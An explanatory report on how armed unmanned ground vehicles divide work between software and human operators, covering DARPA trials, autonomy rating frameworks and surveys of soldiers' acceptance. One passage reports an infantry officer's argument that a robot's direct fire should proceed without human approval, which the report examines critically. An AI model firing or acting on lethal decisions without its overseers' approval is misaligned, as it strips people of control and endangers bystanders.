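# Human Control and Autonomy in Armed Unmanned Ground Vehicles: Where Users and Policy Draw the Line

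## What an armed ground robot does by itself and what a person decides

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A person may drive it remotely, its software may drive it, or the two may share the work. Armies use UGVs to carry supplies, clear mines, dispose of bombs and scout ahead of troops. Armed UGVs carry machine guns, missiles or rockets. A person can leave some parts of an armed UGV's job to its software and keep others.

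On 15 October 2026 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sent four driverless off-road vehicles from RACER, its programme for off-road driving software, to find simulated enemy targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report that US European Command had asked for the trial to learn whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate enemy forces. An operator received a simulated tip, drawn from satellite images, and gave the vehicles their mission. According to OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the US Army's account, the operator only has to mark a grid over a passable corridor to set a route. The vehicles then used their own sensors to assess the terrain. One started up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway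 up, it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. Two more came forward to cover it, a simulated rocket struck a target about 300 yards away, and the last vehicle moved up.

At a staged DARPA event before some two dozen official visitors, software handled the driving, detection and tracking, while a human operator decided whether to fire. The operator received each detection as a cropped image from the vehicle and chose how to respond. "They don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," DARPA's technical adviser Jason Gregory said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The event is good evidence of how DARPA chose to divide the work, but very weak evidence of how well that division would work in combat, because it was staged and, as OKdiario notes, no figures for hits, misses or response times have been released.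 DARPA planned a further trial with soldiers for December 2026.

### Driving the vehicle and approving the shot

Two sets of terms describe these arrangements. The first concerns how a person runs the vehicle. In teleoperation, a person steers it and works its equipment continuously over a radio or cable link. The operator often cannot see the vehicle and knows only what its sensors pick up and the link carries to the screen. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a study for the US Army, gives the example of the "Searcher", a small robot that would climb stairs and explore tunnels and would occupy one trained soldier for as long as it ran.

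In semi-autonomous operation, the vehicle carries out some tasks by itself between human commands, while a person sets the tasks and makes certain decisions. The Council's example was the "Donkey", a carrier for at least 1,000 pounds of supplies that would follow an electronic trail, detour by up to a kilometre around an obstacle, and request guidance in unplanned situations. One person could supervise ten to twelve Donkeys, whereas each Searcher needed its own operator. This reduction in operators is much of the practical case for letting the machine do more.

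The Council set a harder test for full autonomy. The vehicle had to get from one place to another with no human help and carry out its mission among enemies. An unarmed person should not be able to disable it by throwing a blanket over its sensors.

The second set of terms describes a person's role in a decision, above all the decision to engage a target, meaning to use a weapon against it. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each engagement. With a person on the loop, someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, no one can step in; a buried landmine is the oldest example. If the person does nothing, because they are busy, unsure or cut off, an on-the-loop weapon still fires but an in-the-loop weapon does not.

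The same person can be in the loop for one task and on the loop for another. At Fort Knox, the operators followed the vehicles' movements from a control room, which is close to being on the loop for driving, but they were in the loop for firing.

### The steps from finding a target to firing

American military doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" is to establish what the target is and where it is. To "target" is to decide whether to attack it and with what. A person can be involved in any of these steps, and a system that keeps a person involved in one may automate the other five.

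Two more designs from the National Research Council illustrate these choices. The "Wingman" is an unmanned combat vehicle that accompanies a crewed one and follows the section leader's commands. The "Hunter-Killer" is a team of at least ten armed vehicles, each carrying up to five small scouts, that lays an ambush. The committee invented both designs to assess how mature the technology was and did not recommend that the Army build either.

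| Step | Fort Knox team (2026 trial) | Wingman (2002 concept) | Hunter-Killer (2002 concept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator assigns the area, vehicles search it | Section leader assigns a sector, vehicle watches it | People program the mission, scouts watch the site for 30 days or more |
| Fix | Software detects, operator reviews a cropped image | Software tells friendly from enemy combat vehicles | Software sorts friend, foe and noncombatant |
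| Track | Software | Vehicle sends sensor data to the leader in near real time | Scouts pass data to the armed vehicles |
| Target | Operator decides whether to strike | Software recommends a fire command | Software judges the enemy's size and what should trigger the ambush |
| Engage | Only after the operator approves | Only after the leader's "go" | A person approves if the rules of engagement require it |
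| Assess | Last vehicle moves up to look | Vehicle carries damage-assessment sensors | Team makes programmed moves, such as leaving the site |

The Wingman keeps a person in the loop. The Hunter-Killer's supervisor could be either in the loop or on the loop, depending on the rules commanders gave the vehicle, and the hardware would be the same. So you couldn't tell how much control a person has by inspecting the vehicle alone.

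The table also shows how much the software does before a person approves anything. The Wingman's software drafts a fire command, and the section leader answers yes or no. At Fort Knox, software selected and cropped the pictures that the operator judged. Such approval lets a person reject a bad shot, but it protects less against anything the software left out, such as a bystander just outside the cropped picture, unless the operator has another view of the scene.

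An unarmed ground robot can do a good part of the work of an attack by finding targets for others to fire on. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* describes a British Army exercise in Kenya in which two small tracked UGVs scouted ahead of the troops and sent what they saw to the Army's digital targeting network. The tenfold figure comes from the manufacturer, ARX Robotics, and the article gives no baseline for it. As the machine steps get faster, the human step takes up more of the total time, and a commander under fire has an obvious reason to want it shorter.

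### Two meanings of "semi-autonomous"

The word "semi-autonomous" causes trouble because it has one meaning for people who operate vehicles and another for people who write weapons policy.

In the operating sense, "semi-autonomous" describes a vehicle that does some of its tasks itself. The National Research Council defined its semi-autonomous class by the limits on how the vehicle moves, and the class's leading example, the Donkey, has no weapon. Even in this sense, writers use the term loosely. An Army video caption by Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, calls the RACER vehicle semi-autonomous, while DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) credits the same programme with "robust autonomous capabilities". Both labels are defensible because the vehicle finds its own way over rough ground, while soldiers decide where it goes and why.

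In policy, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. National policies word these categories differently, but how the vehicle drives does not determine which one applies. According to the published description, the Fort Knox team combined autonomous driving with a semi-autonomous weapon. Conversely, a soldier could steer a vehicle by joystick while its roof turret selected and fired on targets by itself, which would make it a teleoperated vehicle carrying an autonomous weapon.

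In a second American exercise, in August 2026, the company Forterra ran a driverless Ford F-250 pickup, fitted out for clearing mines, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. When drones attacked it, the truck kept steering itself while an automated turret on board destroyed them, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). An officer at the exercise spoke of "semi-autonomous F-250s", but that label describes the truck. Neither the label nor the article makes clear whether a person approved each shot, and the policy category depends on that.

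Studies of what people accept often use "semi-autonomous" to describe how a vehicle operates, while policies use it to describe a weapon. A soldier who tells a researcher that a semi-autonomous UGV is fine may be picturing something like the Donkey. Counting that answer as support for a semi-autonomous weapon would be a mistake, and counting it as support for a more autonomous one would be a worse mistake.

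### Why land is harder than air or sea

Ground robots have lagged behind drones and unmanned boats. In *The Unmanned Ground Vehicles to be used in future military operations*, Andersson attributes this to the more open space those machines operate in, since the air has less to block movement or radio signals. Twelve vehicles in DARPA's RACER programme covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2023, an average of ten miles an hour. DARPA (2023) reported that rocks, bushes, ditches and trees limited their speed and could disable a vehicle that handled them badly. By the end of the programme, the software drove off-road at speed without GPS, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*.

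Better driving does not remove the other difficulties. Walls, vegetation and folds in the ground hide people from sensors, and on land civilians may be a few metres from a legitimate target. The National Research Council asked only that the Wingman tell friendly combat vehicles from enemy ones. For the Hunter-Killer, which might fire with less supervision, it asked for software that could sort people into friends, foes and noncombatants. This is much harder because a fighter and a farmer can look alike.

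Armies have a strong reason to let vehicles drive themselves, because hills, buildings and enemy jamming all break radio links. On the Council's scale of 0 to 5, a teleoperated vehicle's need for communications rates 5 and a semi-autonomous one's rates 3. But a request for permission to fire also has to travel over a link. When the link fails, a self-driving UGV can carry on to its destination, while its weapon must either hold fire or fire without approval. Better self-driving doesn't remove that choice, and makes it more pressing because vehicles can now go further from the people who control them.

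### From bomb disposal to armed vehicles

Armies tried out remote-controlled land vehicles for breaching minefields at least as early as the Second World War. Modern small armed robots developed from bomb-disposal robots. In 1972 the British Army in Northern Ireland began using the Wheelbarrow, a tracked machine that let a technician deal with a car bomb from a distance. The US Army later put machine guns on the Talon, another bomb-disposal robot, and sent three of the armed version, called SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007. The conversion was a small change because bomb technicians already watched through a camera and worked a tool by remote control, and a gun could replace the tool. Armed UGVs thus took teleoperation, with a person firing the gun, from bomb disposal, where it had been adopted to keep people away from explosions.

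Self-driving came from a separate line of work in logistics. In May 2014 the US Army ran a convoy of seven driverless vehicles at over 40 miles an hour in South Carolina. I-Connect007's *Robots* reports that an Army official named Sadowski then pointed out that replacing sixteen drivers with software would also remove the sixteen rifles they carried. Sadowski suggested considering arming the vehicles, with a soldier as "the remote triggerman". The Fort Knox arrangement follows much the same idea twelve years later.

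In 2019 Defense News reported that the US Army had for years resisted arming UGVs and had no development programme to field one. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin had just fired a Javelin anti-tank missile from an unmanned vehicle, but a person controlled the vehicle remotely, and a consultant at the London arms fair called autonomous weaponry "a bridge too far at the moment". Andersson surveyed Russian, Israeli, Iranian and American vehicles at about the same time and found that most were remotely controlled. The most advanced could navigate and recognise targets, though not well enough for battle. Andersson wrote that all the developers said they wanted a human to pull the trigger. That assurance may have been less firm than it sounded, because Andersson also mentions a Russian plan to test the Marker UGV firing at targets in "automatic mode" in early 2020.

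### Complexity or killing

People are usually said to accept machines acting alone in simple, well-defined tasks, but to want a person to decide in complex or lethal ones. Complexity and lethality are different. A task's complexity depends on how many judgements it needs, how uncertain and changeable its setting is, and how far someone can specify it in advance. A task is lethal if it may kill. The two often occur together, as when a vehicle must pick out a fighter in a crowded street.

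A task's complexity also doesn't determine whether its purpose is to kill. Bringing a wounded soldier back across broken ground under fire is complex, and its purpose is to save a life. An ambush is meant to kill, yet the National Research Council described it as among the most doctrinally straightforward missions a small unit performs, although dangerous and not simple, because soldiers can choose the site and plan the fire beforehand. The turret at Fort Bragg is a different case, a weapon whose targets were machines.

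Acceptance, meaning people's stated willingness to use such a system, work beside it or approve of it, may depend on how complex the task is, on whether the system kills, or on both. People should worry more about the unaided rescue than about a well-planned ambush if only complexity matters, but if only killing matters, they should trust the machine with the rescue and refuse it the ambush, however carefully someone has specified it. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart if they ask only about easy, harmless jobs and difficult, deadly ones.

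## Splitting a mission into tasks and rating how complex each one is

Separating the effect of complexity from the effect of killing requires a way to rate how complex a task is. Rating the autonomy of the whole vehicle does not help, because a vehicle can be more autonomous in one task than in another. The Fort Knox vehicles, for example, found their own way over rough ground but could not fire without permission. Most writers treat autonomy as a spectrum, and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is still no accepted standard for deciding when a weapon is fully autonomous.

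A single spectrum also leaves out how hard the machine's task is. A washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous, because the job is easy. The example comes from the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together government laboratories, military users and contractors to write it, and they drew mostly on military cases.

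A more useful procedure is to list the tasks in a mission, rate how complex each one is, and only then decide what a person should do in each, since the human role should follow from the ratings. A team that starts by promising to keep "a human in the loop" can easily finish its design without settling which decisions the promise covers.

### The three ALFUS axes

ALFUS rates an unmanned system on three axes. Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, the need to work with others, the amount of replanning and the knowledge required. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light, obstacles, radio interference and how quickly any of these change. Human independence is the share of the planning and running the vehicle does itself. Each axis runs from 0 to 10, and NIST describes a few points along each one, paraphrased here.

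| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Teams of teams, all planning done in real time | Smallest margin for error, most change and uncertainty | Almost no human involvement |
| 7 | A team working together, much replanning | Highly changeable, hostile, high risk | Person sets strategic goals, involved 6–35% of the time |
| 4 | One vehicle, limited replanning | Changeable but simple, medium risk | Person approves decisions, involved 36–65% of the time |
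| 1 | One subsystem or skill | Static and simple, low risk | Person decides and sets waypoints, involved 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

For driving, NIST proposes calculating environmental complexity by dividing the number of moves the robot could make by the number that would serve its task. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move will do, so the ratio is 1. If no move will do, the ratio is infinite. The ratio can also be 1 on a bridge, even though the bridge's width greatly affects how hard it is to cross, so the working group added a grade for difficulty. Under this grade, a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle counts as "highly restrictive".

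A rater scores a whole mission by breaking it into subtasks until each is small enough to judge, scoring the smallest ones and combining the scores upwards. In NIST's example, a route reconnaissance includes moving to a position where the vehicle can observe from a safe distance. That subtask scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2. The result is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight, 2.2, and give 7.1. NIST had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total, and for the time being it allowed only weights of zero and one.

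In ALFUS, the mission complexity of an armed vehicle already partly reflects lethality. NIST counts lethality among the functions that can make up a mission, and rules of engagement among the factors that complicate it. Researchers who want to know whether people object to complexity or to killing therefore need to record separately whether a task may kill.

Second, human independence is partly a choice. The other two axes mostly describe the job, but a commander can change the arrangement between vehicle and operator. Time is also a poor measure of independence for armed vehicles. Suppose an armed UGV watches a road for ten hours and requests permission to fire once, and a soldier takes 30 seconds to answer. The soldier is involved for less than 0.1% of the mission, which puts the vehicle near level 10. But the soldier also approved the vehicle's one important decision, and that kind of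 approval corresponds to level 4.

ALFUS is nearly twenty years old and still in use. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) relies on it to argue that putting robots into combat is different from making them autonomous, since people still drive many of these vehicles remotely. The paper's own checklist also covers whether the system can still do its task when the enemy jams its communications, which matters a great deal for a weapon.

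### Four stages, each with its own level

A task such as firing on a target contains several jobs that either a person or a machine could do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. The military steps from "find" to "assess" fit this scheme fairly well: finding and tracking are mostly information gathering, fixing is analysis, targeting is the decision, and engaging is the action. Assessing the result starts the information gathering again.

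The levels go back to a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, when people tended to think a system was either automated or not. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, so a gun at this level has a person in the loop. At level 6 it carries out the option unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, so the person is on the loop. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

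Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose levels of automation carefully because automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it. A soldier who no longer aims the gun, for example, has to check where the software has aimed it. In their model, a designer first considers how each choice affects the person's performance, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. For a weapon, designers should probably consider that harm first.

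Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, also sets a separate level of autonomy for each function, such as guidance or targeting, and allows that level to change during use. The same vehicle could drive itself to a village with high autonomy and enter it with low autonomy.

### One vehicle, four tasks

In this invented example, a tracked UGV with a machine gun works with an infantry squad in and around a village. The scores are illustrative judgements based on the ALFUS descriptions, and another rater could reasonably change most of them by a point or two. The independence score for each task reflects one sensible arrangement.

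| Task | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | What drives the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Follow the squad with ammunition | 3 | 5 | 7 | One goal, and the squad has picked the route, but the ground is rough and people move around the vehicle |
| (b) Watch a fixed sector and report | 2 | 3 | 7 | The vehicle stays still and the sector has set limits; light, weather and foliage change |
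| (c) Fire on a target a soldier has designated | 4 | 5 | 4 | The soldier has chosen the target, but the vehicle must keep hold of it while it moves among cover |
| (d) Support the search of a building where civilians may be present | 8 | 9 | 1 | Constant replanning with a team, short sightlines, weak radio signals, and people whose status is unclear |

The four stages help assign the human role. In (a) the vehicle can handle every stage of the driving with its gun locked, while a soldier watches and can halt it. In (b) it gathers the information and makes a crude first analysis by flagging movement, and a soldier decides what the movement means. In (c) the soldier has analyzed the situation and decided before the vehicle acts, so the software only has to keep the gun on the chosen target. In (d) the vehicle should do little more than gather information, while a soldier judges who is in each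 room and decides every move and shot.

Task (c) is the most useful of the four for learning what people object to, because it is barely more complex than carrying ammunition but its purpose is to kill. An unarmed version of (d) would be the opposite, very complex but unable to shoot anyone.

People more commonly rank vehicles by what they carry. In the introduction to *Digital Infantry Battlefield Solution* (Andžāns, Bērziņš and colleagues, 2016), a collection published by the Estonian robot maker Milrem, Kuldar Väärsi describes supply carriers as relatively easy to imagine and armed UGVs as "a more complex solution". That ranking is a reasonable forecast of what armies would buy first, but it can mislead as a guide to control, because an armed vehicle parked at a gate with its gun locked has an easier job than an unarmed one following soldiers through rubble.

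### An infantry officer's requirements

*Robot as a Member of Combat Unit* (Matejka, 2020) compares what a rifleman lacks in combat across three settings. Matejka, a former mechanised infantry officer, wrote the article while at the Slovak company Unmanned Solutions. On open ground, the unit's own infantry fighting vehicle brings supplies and heavy fire, so a UGV is useful only for adding firepower. In mountains or dense forest, where the fighting vehicle often cannot follow, a UGV also helps with supplies. In a town, it helps with information as well, such as who is behind the next corner. Matejka concludes that direct fire is "crucial" and carrying supplies is "usable", but that gathering information is not crucial for ordinary infantry because reconnaissance units do it.

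These needs lead to two different vehicles. The transport UGV should have superior mobility, probably wheels, and room for a section's rations and spare ammunition. It needs enough autonomy to keep up with the unit without a rifleman's constant attention. The armed UGV should have tracks, armour, good optics and firepower close to that of an infantry fighting vehicle. Matejka assigns both "limited autonomy".

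The argument for that autonomy is the operator's workload. The operator is a rifleman who may have to shoot back at any moment, so a game-style controller that needs both hands is a serious handicap. Matejka therefore calls full remote control unusable and prefers the "human supervised" level from a four-level US Department of Defense chart. At that level the vehicle may start actions by itself, but only within the task a person has given it. The operator would give orders by tapping symbols on a small tablet. For example, the operator could order the vehicle to escort a team on its right, within 20 metres, while watching a 120-degree sector.

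A person would set the fire sectors, arm the weapon and check safety, but Matejka argues that "the direct fire alone has to be independent", because a machine's main advantage over the enemy is its reaction time. In Matejka's example, the UGV would respond to a sniper in a town with automatic fire. "Limited autonomy" thus covers both a carrier that follows soldiers and a gun that fires without their approval, and national weapons policies may treat the gun very differently from task (c).

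Matejka's proposal runs against the usual claim that people want machines to act alone only in simple tasks. A town is the most complex of the three settings, yet Matejka wants the gun to fire there without waiting for a person, reasoning that soldiers die while a person decides. That is a serious argument, but it does not make the judgement any easier for the software. In (c) a soldier has already picked out the target, whereas in the sniper case the software has to work out which window the shot came from and whether the person standing there fired it. This would raise mission complexity from 4 to perhaps 7.

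Matejka also includes two invented after-action reports, one about armed UGVs clearing a town and one about supply UGVs in the mountains. In the first, the fault rate is 33% and troops rarely use the fully autonomous modes, "probably due to persistent distrust". These details show what one experienced officer expected to happen, so citing them as findings would be a mistake.

### How ratings go wrong

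The most common mistake is to average the subtask scores. Suppose the building search has five subtasks, with invented scores for mission complexity: reaching the door (3), climbing the stairs (5), scanning a room (4), sending pictures (2) and telling whether the person in the doorway is a fighter (9). The average is 4.6, close to NIST's description of one vehicle with limited replanning. A commander who saw only the average would not know that the search includes a judgement that could kill a civilian. The highest score matters most in deciding how much a task needs a person, though it ignores how errors build up from one step to the next.

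The lowest score matters most in judging what a vehicle can do. NIST gives the example of a vehicle with poor perception and sophisticated tactical behaviour. Because the tactics depend on what the vehicle perceives, the working group uses the lower score in this case, not the average. It also acknowledges that the steps between levels of autonomy may not be equal. If going from 4 to 5 is a smaller change than going from 8 to 9, an average of such scores has no clear meaning.

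Adding the ratings on the three axes together is even worse. NIST points out that a system rated 5, 5 and 5 has the same total as one rated 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6. The working group generally thought that a single number oversimplifies. In the example above, carrying ammunition totals 15 and firing on a designated target totals 13. Anyone who took a higher total to mean a greater need for supervision would assign more people to supervise carrying the ammunition than firing the weapon.

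Ratings can also go out of date within seconds. Say a soldier designates a gunman for task (c), and a woman steps out of a doorway between the gunman and the UGV. The order and the software are the same, but the environment rating may have gone from 5 to 8, and holding fire now requires a judgement that the soldier never made. NIST distinguishes a nominal level, which describes the task in general, from an instantaneous level, which changes as the mission unfolds. It did not settle how the two are related.

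Under Endsley's shifting levels, control could pass back to a person whenever a task becomes harder, but either the software or a soldier would have to detect the change. The software would have to identify the woman as a civilian whose presence matters, which is much the same judgement the hand-back was supposed to leave to a person. A soldier would have to watch the whole time, which would remove most of the saving in labour. A cautious commander would therefore set the human role for the hardest situation likely to arise, and relax it only where people can confidently rule that situation out.

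Raters also disagree about how complex a task is. NIST warns that ratings of an operator's workload can be highly subjective, and that the workload itself depends on training, experience and physical condition. Some disagreements arise because vehicles differ. A large UGV crosses a ditch easily but gets stuck at a narrow bridge, and the reverse is true of a small one. Others arise because the framework's mission and environment axes overlap. NIST lists adversaries under mission complexity and enemy fire under the environment, and a civilian in a building could reasonably go under either, so one rater may count the civilian twice and another not at all.

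A written reason beside each score, as in the last column of the table, makes such disagreements easier to sort out. If one officer gives task (b) a 2 and another gives it a 6, the first may be picturing a vehicle that reports movement and the second a vehicle that reports enemies.

### Whether levels tell designers anything

Some researchers think level scales cannot be fixed. For decades, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used levels of automation to predict operators' performance, workload and understanding of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these predictions fail in complex work. The main evidence for the predictions came from a review by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 experiments, only four of which included anyone other than students.

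Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed those four studies and added their own simulator experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. The correlation between the level of automation and routine performance was positive in one study, negative in one and zero in three. Five studies, with tasks ranging from flying an airliner to routing drones, are too few to prove that the level of automation never affects performance. But they are enough to show that nobody should use a scale of automation levels to predict an operator's performance, least of all a soldier's under fire.

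The article was a reply to David Kaber, who accepted that the evidence was inconsistent but wanted to make the scales finer-grained rather than abandon them. Kaber argued that levels are convenient, that designers have nothing better, and that the car industry has adopted them for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a convenient model is not much use if it predicts badly, and that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep it. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, takes a middle position, arguing that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its value in design.

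In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan defends the scale by saying that the original paper was never meant to guide design. On that reading, the levels are a way to describe who does what. The four-task table uses them that way, so the criticism does not affect most of it. The criticism would invalidate a rule such as "level 5 is safe for a machine gun", because the level does not indicate whether the soldier who approves each shot has the time or information to refuse one.

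Jamieson and Skraaning also report that several airlines tried to run their cockpits by a fixed scale of automation levels but abandoned it. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids on and off separately, and the combinations did not fit on a single scale. An armed UGV has the same problem because its driving, sensors and gun can be automated separately. Orders for the vehicle need to give a setting for each and name the person who may change it.

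## Finding out what soldiers and officers will accept

A commander can set the level of autonomy separately for an armed UGV's driving, sensors and gun, but soldiers may refuse to work beside it at some levels. Galliott and Wyatt warn in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a unit will probably ignore a robot it distrusts or leave it behind, regardless of doctrine.

No published survey of soldiers appears to separate the effects of complexity, lethality and autonomy for UGVs. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, has the closest design. It crosses lethal and non-lethal military uses of AI with three degrees of automation but does not vary complexity. The studies of soldiers have simpler designs and most are small, so it helps to compare them.

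### One combat mission at four levels of autonomy

In the largest study, the research group that includes Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Almost all were aged 18 to 24, and 45% belonged to the Army. The researchers asked them whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The survey described "potentially lethal" robots at four levels of independence, paraphrased here.

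| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy |
|---|---|
| An operator controls every function | 3% |
| Operators control it, but it performs some preprogrammed functions by itself | 6% |
| It decides how to use force in predefined areas without direct human oversight | about 32% |
| It sets and completes its own tasks in any environment, with no human input, and learns from its mistakes | about 47% |

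The last two figures follow from others in the article. 51.7% of cadets were at least somewhat willing to deploy with the robot that uses force in predefined areas, and 16.6% were unsure. For the most independent robot, refusals ranged from 41.9% in the Navy to 50% in the Air Force, or about 47% overall when the services are weighted by size. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" would refuse to deploy with such a robot, but their figures support this only if cadets who were unsure are counted as refusing.

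Willingness falls as the robot becomes more independent. The largest drop comes when the software starts deciding how to use force, with refusals rising by 26 percentage points. Before that step, the robot's independent functions could have been as harmless as steering. Refusals rise by another 15 points when the robot may work anywhere and choose its own tasks, which makes its job much harder to specify in advance.

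These two rises fit the idea that killing and complexity both put people off, but they don't prove it, because each new description changed several things at once. The description of the robot that decides how to use force also removed its human overseer. The description of the most independent robot added an unlimited area, goals of its own and the ability to learn. A cadet who refused to deploy with that robot may have objected to any of these.

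The survey also included no easy, harmless task for comparison. Every cadet considered a combat mission, so nobody knows how many would have accepted a fully independent robot that only delivered water.

### Carrying supplies, watching and shooting

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It reports on four questionnaires that soldiers, most of them American, filled in after Army exercises or online between December 2023 and September 2024. Eighty-eight people wrote free-text answers about fully autonomous lethal weapons, and 140 rated statements about battlefield robots in general. Groups of 22 and 10 stated the confidence level an AI system's report would need before they acted on it.

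Some soldiers would never use an autonomous lethal weapon, some would accept one if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let AI identify, target and engage. In general, soldiers were more comfortable with AI in non-lethal tasks, such as target detection, identification and surveillance.

Identifying a target can be harder than firing at one that someone has already identified. If soldiers are still happier to let AI identify a target than to let it fire, they seem more concerned about AI killing people than about the complexity of the task. Calling identification non-lethal is also questionable, since a soldier may shoot someone because the software misidentified them.

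Other answers suggest that the complexity of a task matters. Respondents had less confidence in the ability of autonomous systems to move around and provide security, and they listed inflexibility in unexpected situations among the weaknesses. These soldiers doubted that the machines could drive well across broken ground, even though that task does not involve lethal force.

Böhm and colleagues asked ten military practitioners to choose up to three roles in which UGVs had the most short-term potential. Nine chose carrying supplies, five chose evacuating casualties, and five chose bomb disposal and engineering. Two chose direct fire support, one chose a UGV that works as a loitering mine, and nobody chose autonomous attack or replacing infantry.

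The votes for casualty evacuation are the most informative because the job is complex but saves lives. It beat direct fire support by five votes to two, as we would expect if the practitioners drew the line between saving and killing rather than between simple and complex tasks. However, they were judging what armies could soon put to use, not what they themselves would approve of. They may also have pictured a soldier driving the evacuation vehicle by remote control, in which case their votes have little to do with autonomy.

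The same ten people rated eight statements from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.58. The two statements with the most support, at 4.9 each, were that UGVs near the front should be cheap, modular and expendable, and that armies should develop them together with drones, reconnaissance and digital command systems. The two statements most relevant to simple and complex tasks, one about support and risk-reducing roles and the other about the constraints on direct combat use, scored lowest, at 4.3 each. This gap means little, since six of the ten people changing their rating by one point would shift the average by 0.6. The statements also expressed the paper's own findings and recommendations, so the high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

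The paper also includes a matrix that rates autonomous attack as low in readiness and very high in combat risk. Böhm and colleagues drew it up themselves, so it is not further evidence of what the practitioners thought.

A set of Estonian interviews comes closest to comparing a simple military task with a complex one. *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024) analyses these interviews, held from July to September 2021 with fourteen officers, two non-commissioned officers and two civil servants. The officers ranged from second lieutenant to lieutenant general. Each interview had 21 open-ended main questions and usually lasted about an hour.

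The interviewees generally thought that machine decision-making would be problematic, if not impossible, in the changing conditions of war. Pekarev gives the example that a robot might secure a position better than soldiers could, but nobody could reduce the decision to use minimal force to simple rules. Both tasks may involve shooting, so they differ mainly in how fully someone can specify them beforehand. This contrast supports the usual claim better than a comparison between carrying supplies and attacking, though it comes from a handful of conversations.

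### A rescue robot and an exploding one

Two simulation studies, one Dutch and one Finnish, help to separate two influences on what soldiers will accept: the complexity of the mission and the robot's ability to kill. The Dutch soldiers worked with an unarmed robot on a complicated mission, and the Finnish soldiers worked with a robot that could blow itself up beside a tank.

The Dutch study, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), describes a mission after an explosion in a block of flats. Nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team looks for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team consists of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots with cameras, heat sensors and microphones. The researchers gave the robots the abilities they expected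 such machines to have in about eight years, but left out weapons because the Dutch Ministry of Defence did not envisage arming them.

Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality and discussed a week later what mattered to them. They expected the robots to find victims, measure heart rates and detect injuries, but wanted them kept in a supporting role, with people responsible. They considered human perception and judgement critical for triage, which means deciding whom to treat first.

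So soldiers can want a person to decide even when the robot is unarmed. This counts against the view that they want human control only over killing, although triage is an imperfect test because a bad decision can still lead to a death. The study also had no easy task for comparison, and the researchers chose the scenario to bring out moral problems.

Several of the same soldiers said that human control was important but shouldn't add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. A soldier who asks for human control may therefore want to make a few important decisions and be able to see what the robot is doing, rather than approve each step.

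The Finnish study is much larger. *Defining Autonomous Functionalities of Narrow Artificial Intelligences* (Andersson, Laine and Okkonen, 2025) describes 48 simulated battles in which a platoon defended itself against a mechanised infantry company. In 44 of them, the platoon had 16 Laykkas, small disposable UGVs that can carry a machine gun or destroy themselves next to a target. Nearly all of the 458 people who rated the vehicles were conscripts.

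Officers, not an AI, operated the Laykkas. In half the battles, soldiers could shout to the officers. In the other half, the officers sat apart and pretended to be an AI, and soldiers could reach them only by sending orders through a screen. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, and it lets them study how people use a machine that nobody has built yet.

Across the questions about the autonomous Laykka, 26% to 54% of answers were positive, 41% to 61% neutral and 5% to 17% negative. Conscripts said that having the vehicles in front made them feel safer, and that it was comforting during a withdrawal to know that something was slowing the enemy down. They also liked the idea of sending a UGV to fetch a wounded soldier.

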